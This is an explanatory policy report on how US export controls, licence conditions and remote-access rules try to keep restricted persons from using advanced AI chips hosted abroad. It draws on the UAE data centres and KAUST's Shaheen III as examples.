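# Hosting AI compute under foreign jurisdiction: how restricted persons are excluded and what the controls can guarantee

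## What does it mean to host AI chips abroad, and who is a restricted person?

Hosting AI compute under foreign jurisdiction means running advanced AI chips in a data centre in one country while another country's export controls still apply to them. Export controls are laws that restrict which goods and technology may leave a country, where they may go and who may have them. American controls matter most here because American companies design most of the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods with both civil and military uses. Buyers abroad usually get advanced AI chips on the condition that certain people, companies and public bodies do not use them. The rules, licences and contracts that impose this condition differ a good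 deal on whom they exclude.

Researchers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, visited the United Arab Emirates in late 2024. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* describes three data centres that the Emirati AI company G42 and its subsidiary Khazna were building there for Microsoft, with room for the equivalent of nearly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In a simplified version set in Abu Dhabi, Nvidia designed the chips, Microsoft owns them and runs them as part of its cloud service, and Khazna put up the building. A hypothetical software company in Nairobi rents time on the chips over the internet and sells a diagnostic tool to hospitals. It never touches a chip and may never send anyone to the Emirates.

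### Five parties and the laws that reach them

The chip supplier is whoever sells the hardware into the country, often a chain of firms. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces chips from the designer to server builders such as Dell, and sometimes on through a distributor and a smaller reseller. American law applies to all of them. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR covers US-origin items wherever they are, and certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. A foreign reseller is therefore liable in its own right. Nvidia is liable for what a reseller does later only if it had "knowledge" of the plan, but a seller that sees warning signs must ask questions and may not deliberately avoid learning the answers.

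The owner holds title to the chips. American law applies to Microsoft both as an American company and as a holder of controlled goods, but would apply to G42, if it were the owner, mainly through the goods. Emirati law applies to property in the Emirates whoever owns it, and under the EAR, obeying one country's law does not excuse breaking the other's. BIS also limits who may become an owner. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a BIS rule from that July, lets Emirati government agencies and eight named American companies, including Microsoft, receive advanced AI chips there without a licence. G42 and its cloud business Core42 have the same permission until 6 April 2027. The agencies' permission does not cover state-owned corporations.

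The operator runs the machines and decides who gets an account. In the example, the operator is again Microsoft, but an owner can hire someone else to do the job. Emirati law applies to the operator because the data centre is in the UAE. American law applies too. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), reads a BIS rule of November 2026 as binding anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

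American law has less power over the customer, the company in Nairobi. The customer receives no controlled goods, and BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service was outside the EAR, a position it partly abandons in the November 2026 rule. Kenyan law and the contract with Microsoft bind the customer directly. Washington influences the customer through the operator, much as governments use banks to check their clients for money laundering. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison and argues that companies that rent out computing power should keep records on their customers, verify what they do and cut them off if they break the rules.

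The phrase "end user" is used in two senses. In the July 2026 rule, it covers parties that receive the hardware, such as G42. In the cloud business, it usually means whoever finally uses the computing, such as the hospital or a client for whom the Kenyan company trains a model. This section uses the second sense. An operator may never learn this end user's name, but the November 2026 rule still takes the end user into account. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, the rule extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one.

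Real arrangements can involve more parties than this, and each one has to be checked. A BIS rule of January 2025, since rescinded, allowed for one party owning a data centre, another guarding it, and others owning, digitally securing and using the computers, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

### Exports, re-exports and country groups

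Under the EAR, an export is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as flying a rack of servers from California to Abu Dhabi. Sending the rack on to Riyadh is a re-export, a movement from one foreign country to another, and American law applies even if no American takes part. An in-country transfer is a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country, even if the rack doesn't move. Selling the rack to a neighboring tenant is a transfer, and a new use by the same owner can be one too.

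A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's country, even though nothing is shipped. BIS counts visual inspection and conversation as release, so an engineer in Seattle who shows controlled design files to an Indian colleague has legally exported them to India. Showing the files to an Indian technician in Abu Dhabi would be a deemed re-export. The concept matters to hosting because data centres employ people of many nationalities. It does not ordinarily cover customers who only run programs on a distant chip, because doing so does not reveal how the chip is designed.

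The EAR's country groups largely determine where goods may go. Group A holds various sets of partners, with A:5 among the most favoured. Countries in group B qualify for some licensing exceptions. Group D is divided by type of concern, with D:3 for chemical and biological weapons, D:4 for missile technology and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists China, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Nicaragua and North Korea among the D:5 countries. China here includes Hong Kong. Macau is not in the group, so the chip rules refer to "D:5 or Macau".

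A country's group does not by itself determine whether AI chips sent there need a licence. In July 2026 BIS moved the Emirates from D:3 and D:4 to A:5 but kept the licence requirement for advanced AI chips going there, except to approved recipients. A licence requirement for a country also does not make its people restricted persons. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), the hardware needed a licence for about 40 countries before November 2026. BIS then added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS worries that chips sent to Brazil may be sent on to other countries, but that does not make a Brazilian bank that wants to rent computing power a restricted person.

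### What the restrictions are meant to prevent

The oldest concern is diversion, in which somebody transfers the chips to a place or an owner that the authorisation does not allow. Guards, inventories and inspections are the natural safeguards, because a stolen server has to leave the building.

A restricted person, such as a company that could not lawfully buy AI chips, can use them over a network while every chip stays where it should be. CSIS warns that, in the Emirates, computing power can be diverted even while the hardware remains secure. The November 2026 rule is aimed at this problem. In announcing it, BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments.

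Model weights can be stolen even if the chips stay where they are. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone who copies the files containing them can run the model on other hardware without its developer's consent. A data centre in Abu Dhabi that serves an American company's model has to hold a copy of the weights, so a spy or a bribed technician there could steal them. The January 2025 rule made the weights of the most advanced closed models a controlled item. The November 2026 rule removed that control, so their protection depends largely on the security of the companies that hold them.

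The remaining aim is to stop permitted customers from putting the chips to forbidden uses, such as weapons work or, reportedly under the confidential agreement between Microsoft and G42, surveillance. Even when BIS approves a recipient in the Emirates, the EAR's separate prohibitions on particular uses still apply. Operators have less information to work with for this aim than for the others. Heim and colleagues judge that billing records and basic technical data would probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing it uses, but that an operator could not see what kind of data is in the training set without access to the customer's code and files.

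Avellar and Grunewald sort the methods for checking compliance by location, user and use, which closely match three of these aims. Their scheme doesn't cover weight theft, which seems right because the thief may not be a customer, in which case checking customers won't find him.

### Six tests for a restricted person

US export rules differ on how to treat someone who has held more than one citizenship. The EAR's rule on deemed exports uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for its own staff, explains that the US arms export regulations (ITAR) count every country where the person holds or has held citizenship. A Chinese citizen who later became Canadian is therefore treated as Canadian under the EAR but as both Canadian and Chinese under ITAR. An operator that writes "no Chinese nationals" into its terms has to specify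 which test it is using.

Residence is easy to confuse with present location, but a person who travels changes location without changing residence. An access rule that blocks connections from a D:5 country checks location, so it blocks someone visiting from an allied country but admits a Chinese company's staff in Dubai.

Some arrangements base access on the employer instead. A university or company gets the account, and its staff can use the chips because of its standing. This suits research institutions, which can take responsibility for their staff's work, but it is hard to tell who owns an employer from its name and address.

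For advanced AI chips, BIS decides who is restricted mainly by the headquarters of a firm's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its ownership chain. A firm is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the firm operates. Guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that this includes subsidiaries abroad, after a year of confusion (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). The November 2026 rule applies the same test to rented computing, but only above 12 million units of BIS's measure of processing performance. TechCrunch estimates that this is about 750 H100 chips (cited in The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026).

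The main list that names restricted parties individually is the Entity List, BIS's register of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The list is weak against unlisted subsidiaries because a legally separate company historically did not inherit its parent's listing, as National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* explains. In September 2025, BIS wrote a rule to cover foreign companies that listed parties own by half or more. The rule adds their stakes together, so 30% and 20% held by two listed firms would be enough. BIS then suspended the rule, and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Even in force, the rule would consider only ownership, whereas Holland & Knight read the data-centre rule of November 2026 as also requiring a check of who controls the company. A company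 in which a listed Chinese group holds 40% of the shares and appoints the board might therefore count as Chinese-controlled under the data-centre rule but fall outside the ownership rule.

Unlike the other criteria, purpose can restrict anyone. In May 2025 BIS warned that training AI models for companies based in China or other embargoed countries is a sign of possible use in weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Purpose can also exempt a use from restriction. The November 2026 rule exempts computing used only to recommend products or content to shoppers and viewers, even for a Chinese company, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS.

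Four invented people show how far the tests diverge:

- A Chinese citizen lives in Saudi Arabia, works for a Saudi university and models groundwater.
- A Singaporean engineer in Singapore works for the local subsidiary of a Chinese retailer and builds only product recommendations.
- An Emirati employee of an Emirati bank logs in from a hotel in Beijing to finish a fraud-detection model.
- A Jordanian living in Dubai manages a shell company there. Its sole owner is a trading firm in Istanbul that is on the Entity List, and the shell is quietly training a model for a military-intelligence service in a D:5 country.

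The table treats D:5 countries and Macau as the restricted places.

| Test | Chinese researcher, Saudi university | Singaporean engineer, Chinese-owned firm | Emirati visiting Beijing | Manager of the Dubai shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Residence or present location | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed by residence, restricted by location | Allowed |
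| Employer's own country | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Headquarters of ultimate parent | Allowed | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Entity List | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed now, restricted if the 50% rule takes effect |
| Purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |

At present no two tests exclude the same person, and an operator that checks only where the employer is registered admits all four. Applying every test at once would exclude all four, including a hydrologist and a travelling bank employee whose work raises no concern. This would affect a host university that recruits internationally more than a cloud company.

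A shell company is the hardest case. Its manager has an unremarkable passport and address, its parent is headquartered outside D:5, and its name appears on no list. Only its purpose distinguishes it from a permitted customer, and the operator usually learns a customer's purpose first from the customer.

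## What legal power does the United States have over who uses chips abroad?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the statute behind the EAR, authorises BIS to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of goods, software and technology. On an ordinary reading, this does not cover the manager of the Dubai shell company, who rents time on chips that somebody else imported. For years the US government therefore tried to exclude restricted users by regulating the sellers of the chips, the operators that run them and any Americans who help. In November 2026 BIS wrote a rule about renting itself, though some lawyers doubt that it has the authority to do so.

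### How the law follows a chip

Under "foreign direct product" rules, the EAR apply to a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Abu Dhabi even if it never enters the United States. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, counts more than a dozen of these rules, some tied to particular countries and others to particular buyers or goods. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a chip also stays under American jurisdiction when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

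The law continues to apply after delivery. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to sell, finance, store, use or service a controlled item while knowing that a violation involving it has occurred or is about to occur. An operator in Abu Dhabi that discovers it bought smuggled servers cannot lawfully keep running them, and a bank that lends against them may also be liable. "Knowledge" here includes awareness that a violation is highly probable. Morgan Lewis describes a July 2025 settlement in which an exporter accepted a $140 million penalty for violations it had reason to know about, the first BIS settlement to rest on that part of the definition.

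Enforcing these rules abroad is harder. BIS can fine a foreign company itself, but an arrest requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition. Avellar and Grunewald add that tracing a chip through a series of foreign owners may be impractical unless the governments concerned cooperate, because the evidence is in foreign companies' records. BIS therefore often cannot track the hardware, even though US legal jurisdiction over it is very broad.

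### What BIS decided about renting

BIS set out its position on cloud computing in three advisory opinions, which are written answers to questions about particular facts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them. In 2009 BIS concluded that when a customer uses a provider's computers to produce controlled technology and then sends the results abroad, the exporter is the customer, not the provider. In 2011 it added that the provider needs no deemed-export licence for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it concluded that software is not exported when customers run it in the cloud without downloading it.

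The reasoning in each case depends on what the customer receives. Someone who rents computing power receives no chip, program or design. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, BIS wrote that the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The opinions settled who the exporter was but not who counts as the end user of the chips, though their reasoning leaves only the data centre that took delivery. A company in Shenzhen that rents a thousand processors in Malaysia has received nothing that BIS controls, so on this view BIS has no grounds to ask about it.

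That answer made sense in 2009, when the worry was whether cloud companies would need export licences for their customers' files. It became a problem after October 2022, when BIS began restricting AI chips because of what people could compute with them. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that Chinese companies that could not obtain the chips were able to rent them in third countries, including several in Southeast Asia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, connects this with the sudden rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of American AI chips, though it grants that some of the imports were probably on their way to China. Latham & Watkins point out that the opinions were fact-specific and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. Companies nevertheless built their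 compliance systems on them. As late as the summer of 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still treated the regulation of cloud access under the EAR as a future possibility.

### Conditions on a licence

Where hardware needed a licence, BIS could always indirectly restrict who rented it by refusing to approve the shipment unless the operator promised to keep certain people off the machines. This did not require BIS to claim that renting is an export. Shaheen III in Saudi Arabia runs under conditions of this kind.

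The method works only when the exporter needs a licence, because BIS attaches the conditions to it. Until November 2026, a non-Chinese operator in Malaysia or Singapore could import the chips without one. The July 2026 rule for the Emirates likewise meant that BIS could no longer use individual licences to impose conditions on approved buyers.

The fullest public example is the Data Center Validated End User programme, which BIS created in October 2024 and abolished in November 2026. A Validated End User (VEU) is a buyer that BIS approves in advance to receive listed goods without a licence for each shipment. BIS had run a VEU programme for China and India, and the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) extended it to data centres in any country where advanced AI chips needed a licence, except those in group D:5.

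An applicant had to disclose much about its business to BIS and the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. It had to list its current and potential customers, unless a law or similarly exceptional circumstance prevented it, and disclose its dealings with organisations on American sanctions and export lists. It also had to describe who could physically enter the data centre and who could reach the machines through an account or a network ("logical" access). Cloud providers had to explain how they verified tenants' identities and controlled their permissions. A technology control plan had to state how much computing each type of use required, which an inspector could have compared with actual consumption. A company could not qualify unless its own government also gave the United States assurances about safe and secure use.

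BIS then set conditions in an approval letter. The rule gave examples: no access for people working for entities or countries of concern, no access for anyone acting for a party on the Entity List, and no computing power above set thresholds for either kind of customer. These conditions concern remote users, whom BIS did not then claim to regulate directly. The operator accepted them to get the chips.

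The continuing duties appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)*, the text of the regulation. By 15 July and 15 January each year, the operator had to report:

- its current inventory of chips received under the authorisation
- when each delivery arrived and who received it
- how it was using the computing power
- its current customers, with a description of what each was using.

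American officials could review the records on site, and BIS could suspend or revoke the status. The operator could transfer chips only to another of its own approved sites, not to anyone else in the country.

On paper this was a serious regime because it combined an inventory of chips with a list of customers, but it had two weaknesses. First, the reports came from the operator twice a year, so if a restricted customer rented a cluster in February and left by June, BIS had to rely on the operator to include it. Second, the conditions lapsed if the goods stopped needing a licence for that destination, so a change in US trade policy could release an operator from its promises about chips it already had.

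Avellar and Grunewald note that the EAR's general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs, and cite the Data Center VEU programme as the exception. Now that the programme has ended, an operator has to keep inventory logs only if some other authorisation or contract requires it. BIS's other records show how many chips a company has received over time, but not how many it still has.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

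In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to make such conditions nearly universal. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to wartime rationing. Close allies had almost unrestricted access, arms-embargoed countries had none, and a middle group that included India, Poland and the Emirates got national quotas. The rule also split the data-centre authorisation into a "universal" version, which let an approved company build in most of the world, and a "national" version, which let an operator exceed its country's ordinary quota.

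The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It withdrew a draft replacement in March 2026, and BIS formally rescinded the original that November. For eighteen months the rule stayed in the regulations unenforced, which Morgan Lewis calls "regulatory purgatory". The quotas ended, but the firm observes that officials kept imposing many of the same customer checks case by case, in individual licences and bilateral deals. Those documents are harder to read than the rule was.

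### What the January 2026 rule requires for China

One set of these terms is public, and it covers chips going to China itself. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that BIS would refuse to license chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 for users in China and Macau. BIS would instead consider each application individually, provided the exporter certified a list of facts, including several about people who would never handle the chips.

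The exporter must confirm that no party on the Entity List, and no military or military-intelligence user, will get remote access to the chips. It must obtain a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and pass it to BIS. It must also list the "remote end users" to whom the buyer intends to rent computing power, if they are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify two further promises: that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to a user the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees, and that no forbidden party will get remote access to an algorithm trained on them.

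The last two promises go beyond anything in the Data Center VEU because they also cover what the computation produces, even after the computing has finished. A military laboratory that never rents a chip could still benefit from a model that a permitted company trained. BIS tried to prevent that with these promises, though it is unclear how anyone would detect a breach.

The KYC provisions are looser than they first appear. In the preamble, the buyer employs "rigorous" procedures, but the operative text only requires the exporter to obtain a description of them and submit it. It sets no minimum standard, such as tracing a customer's owners to a given percentage. The list covers intended users at the time of the application, and the rule sets no schedule for updating it, whereas a validated data centre had to report its customers every six months. The eight named places are also far fewer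 than the 22 countries in group D:5 plus Macau, so a company from Myanmar would not appear on the list, although the ban on military users would still apply to it. BIS undertakes to check the certifications routinely and can add conditions to any licence, so practice may be stricter than the text.

The exporter is responsible, but it must get nearly all its information from the buyer. The law firm Morgan Lewis warns companies not to rely on boilerplate clauses and self-certifications. It adds that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export controls apply to them.

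In the same rule, BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur, where inspectors could presumably reach them more easily. This difference is starting to matter less in practice. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (December 2026) that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China.

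### Forbidden uses and Americans who help

BIS could act against certain uses even where it had issued no licence to which it could attach conditions. The EAR restrict the conduct of "US persons", which covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and companies organised under American law. Without a licence, they may not knowingly support work on weapons of mass destruction, or military-intelligence work for certain countries. This control applies even if nothing is shipped. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) notes that BIS's rule of October 2022 extended restrictions on US persons to parts of the chip business even where no goods subject to the EAR were involved.

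An American engineer at an Emirati cloud company could therefore break the law by knowingly helping the Dubai shell train its model, whatever chips the company used. Her Emirati colleague would not be covered as a US person. The engineer might reasonably not know what the model was for, in which case the control would not apply to her. The control also does not cover civilian work, which is what most customers will say they are doing.

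In its May 2025 policy statement, BIS warned about training AI models for companies based in D:5 countries, to make it harder for suppliers to plead ignorance. It did not create a new prohibition, but a supplier who knows that a data centre does such training has seen a red flag, and ignoring it risks a finding that the supplier "knew". Accompanying guidance listed eleven warning signs, according to Morgan Lewis. One is a customer that rents out computing power and cannot affirm that its users are headquartered outside China. BIS also recommended extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

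Foreign operators faced a different threat. Mondaq reports that a foreign company training such a model could be added to the Entity List if the model could support the forbidden uses. Washington can punish a company this way even when it cannot arrest the people who run it, because a data-centre business has poor prospects without American chips. But the statement left much unresolved. For example, a Chinese retailer training a model to forecast demand for shoes is training it for a company headquartered in a D:5 country, but nobody would call that military intelligence. Morgan Lewis concluded in February 2026 that American law contained no general ban on Chinese access to data centres and that there was "a path to be walked".

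### The headquarters rule and the word "for"

The headquarters test for advanced AI chips comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. It required a licence to send the chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" that the test restricts. Its main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from buying through foreign subsidiaries.

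BIS guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the older requirement for the most powerful chips still applied. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement from one section of the EAR to another, where it became part of the new worldwide licensing scheme. When BIS stopped enforcing the scheme, exporters could not tell whether they still had to meet the older requirement. The guidance also allowed genuine data-centre operators acting consistently with the EAR to go on using, storing and servicing their chips until further notice. Those verbs come almost directly from General Prohibition 10, so the allowance was presumably meant to reassure operators that they would not have to switch off hardware immediately.

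None of this settled whether chips that a Malaysian company buys and rents to a Chinese company count as chips "for" the Chinese company. In the preamble to its November 2026 rule, BIS said that they can, and that they could have since 2023. As Holland & Knight describes it, BIS claims that the 2023 control covers exports on behalf of a restricted company, for example where that company is the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than half of the data centre's total computing power. BIS advised anyone who had violated the requirement under this reading to report themselves.

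The *Toaster* commentary treats this as sleight of hand, and a fair amount of evidence supports that view. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention renting, and BIS had told companies for years that providing computing power was outside the EAR. The May 2025 statement treated training for Chinese customers as a warning sign of something else, which is odd if the training was already unlawful in itself when the customer was large enough. But the idea predates 2026. In its October 2024 rule on data centres, BIS had described its 2023 controls as covering certain uses conducted "on behalf of" restricted companies. The reading seems most plausible where an operator buys chips to fill a building for a single Chinese tenant that signed up beforehand. It is much weaker for a general cloud company whose largest customer happened to grow past 50%.

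### Renting as an end use

The November 2026 rule gives BIS a broader control that does not depend on the word "for" in the older one. Formally, it still regulates the movement of chips. A new section of the EAR, 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips if the sender knows they are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies more than 12 million units of computing power. BIS measures this as "total processing performance" (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 and the limit is equivalent to 757 H100s. The *Toaster* commentary calculates that five of Nvidia's newer GB200 racks, with 72 processors each, would exceed it.

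Chips that have already arrived are a harder case because nobody is shipping them. According to BIS, an operator that starts using them for a restricted customer above the threshold changes their end use, which counts as an in-country transfer. National Law Review notes that chips that needed no licence on delivery can therefore need one years later because of a new tenant. Operators that were already above the threshold and want to continue have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

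BIS relies on suppliers to find out who uses the chips. A supplier must be able to show what checks the data centre makes on its customers' ownership and control. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knows of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. This usefully shifts the burden of proof, because a vague answer from the operator can now stop the sale, whereas under the older guidance it was a reason to ask again. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that even where no licence is needed, the supplier must notify the recipient that a later change of use may require one.

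As BIS reads it, the older control measures something different from the new one. The table shows four hypothetical data centres, each with one Chinese customer renting H100s for general AI work.

| Data centre | Chinese customer's share | TPP rented | 2023 control (over half the computing power) | 2026 control (over 12 million TPP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abroad, 10,000 chips, 4,000 rented | 40% | 63.3 million | Not covered | Covered |
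| Abroad, 1,000 chips, 600 rented | 60% | 9.5 million | Covered | Not covered |
| Abroad, 1,000 chips, 400 rented | 40% | 6.3 million | Not covered | Not covered |
| In the United States, 10,000 chips, 6,000 rented | 60% | 95.0 million | Not covered | Not covered |

A Chinese company could stay under both limits by renting a few hundred chips from each of several unrelated operators. BIS adds together data centres that share resources and workloads, so the company could not easily pool the chips to train one large model, but it could run finished models on them. In the last row, the chips are in Virginia and have never left the country, so the *Toaster* commentary concludes that the rule does not apply to them. On that reading, a Chinese company can rent chips in Virginia without the licence it would need in Abu Dhabi, though American officials can inspect a data centre in Virginia without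 asking another government.

It is uncertain whether ECRA permits all of this. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked that power. The rule's legal basis looks strongest for new shipments, since BIS has long controlled exports according to what the recipient will do with them. It looks weakest for installed chips that stay in the same racks under the same owner. The 90-day licences are supposed to grant relief from a specific prohibition, but WilmerHale could not find that prohibition in the rule.

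### The Remote Access Security Act

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the government control remote access under ECRA, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. The House version, as quoted by Latham & Watkins, defines remote access as a foreign person's access, from a different location, to an item under American jurisdiction through a network connection such as the internet or a cloud service. The access can be "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent". The Secretary of Commerce must also determine that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

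This definition depends on whether the user is foreign and where the user is in relation to the machine. It applies whether or not the chip has been exported, so the Act would allow BIS to regulate a Chinese company's use of a data centre in Virginia. The Act would not restrict anybody until BIS wrote rules specifying which items and users need a licence. Those rules could cover a narrow set of AI chips or a much wider range of technology.

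The House first passed a version of the bill in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Mike Lawler reintroduced the bill in April 2025, and the House approved it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. Its definition is more specific about purposes and mentions training AI models that could help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, carry out offensive cyber operations or conduct abusive surveillance.

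Supporters argue mainly for consistency, saying it makes little sense to let a company rent a chip that it is considered too dangerous to own. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said that American chips in data centres outside China were fuelling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Senate bill, said that BIS had "no authority to require a license" for remote access. Anyone challenging the November rule could now quote that statement against BIS.

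Critics mostly accept that there is a gap but object to how far the remedy goes. Blaze Media's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the House bill goes well beyond closing the loophole and gives the Commerce Department broad discretion. It argues that friendly countries will build on other technology if they think Washington can abruptly cut them off, and that ordinary use of a monitored service deserves lighter treatment than a huge training run or a transfer of model weights. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) raises a more practical concern for cloud companies, warning of significant disruption to compliance systems that have been based for nearly twenty years on the assumption that selling computing power is not exporting.

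The complaint that the Act is too broad is fair to its text, which covers every foreign person and, through the word "negligent", may expose people who never meant to use anything forbidden. It is weaker as a prediction of how BIS would use the power. BIS already has sweeping power over physical exports, yet it lets most goods go to most countries without a licence. The November rule's threshold and its exemption for shopping recommendations suggest that BIS would regulate remote access selectively too, though a later administration could choose otherwise. Passing the Act would also largely remove the doubt about BIS's authority to make future rules, which should appeal to operators that must decide by February whether to apply for a licence.

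The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November 2026. Eastland reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other chip bills to the annual defence legislation, including the Chip Security Act on verifying where chips are. If the Senate does not pass the Remote Access Security Act before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

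## How does an operator keep restricted people off a machine?

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), a research university in Saudi Arabia, has put many of its access rules and application forms online, so it is possible to follow a user of its Shaheen III supercomputer from first application to running job. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the machine, which has two partitions. The CPU partition has 4,608 nodes, or linked computers, with ordinary AMD processors. The GPU partition, according to KAUST's *Shaheen III GPU*, has 2,800 Nvidia GH200 chips, each of which combines an H100 with a CPU. That is nearly four times the November 2026 rule's threshold for computing power offered to restricted companies.

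The GPUs arrived later than planned. In 2022 HPE expected the whole system to be running in 2023 (insideHPC, *‘Shaheen III’*, 2022). According to KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East's most powerful supercomputer*, HPE transferred the GPUs in October 2025 under licence conditions set by BIS, and the university planned to open them to users in early 2026. The licence is not public, so it is unclear how much of the delay it caused.

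The fullest public rules are in KAUST's *High-Performance Computing Systems Procedures for Terms and Conditions of Usage* (October 2024). They cover Shaheen's CPU partition and Ibex, a smaller cluster with some GPUs. Shaheen's GPU partition has a separate policy.

### The employer's letter

Suppose the Chinese hydrologist from the earlier example works for a university in Riyadh and wants time on Shaheen's CPU partition. According to KAUST's *Apply for Access*, KAUST has to approve her employer, then her project and then her. KAUST's own staff and students skip the first step.

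A manager at a university in Riyadh signs a letter based on a template from KAUST (2024), which runs the Shaheen supercomputer. The university promises not to use Shaheen for intelligence work or for work on weapons, rockets, drones or satellites, and confirms that it knows the American export rules. It also names its principal investigators, the senior researchers who may submit projects and approve colleagues' requests for accounts. KAUST checks the university's name against American lists of restricted parties and accepts only investigators with a suitable job title. It has only the manager's signed promise about how the university will use the machine.

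This is the employer test, and it takes KAUST little work because KAUST can leave the Riyadh university to decide which of its people should get an account. The letter is also stricter than KAUST's own procedures, which forbid work on drones only if the drones could deliver weapons. A team simulating crop-spraying drones would comply with the procedures but break the promise its employer made in the letter.

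### Citizenship and the screening list

KAUST admits outside organisations and individuals from two groups of countries, Computer Tier 1 and Computer Tier 3, which it takes from a section of the EAR. Together they cover most of the world. China and Russia are in Tier 3, so the hydrologist qualifies. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria are in neither tier, so an Iranian colleague working on the same groundwater model would not qualify. Read literally, the rule also excludes Americans and Canadians, because the tiers omit the United States and Canada. This is presumably an accident that arose because KAUST screens people with a list that American officials wrote to classify the destinations of computers.

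KAUST has no such list for its own members. Its procedures admit "authorized" faculty, students and staff, so an Iranian doctoral student at KAUST might get an account that an Iranian in Riyadh could not. Outside access may be more restricted than the published tiers indicate, because KAUST also makes it subject to the conditions of its export licences.

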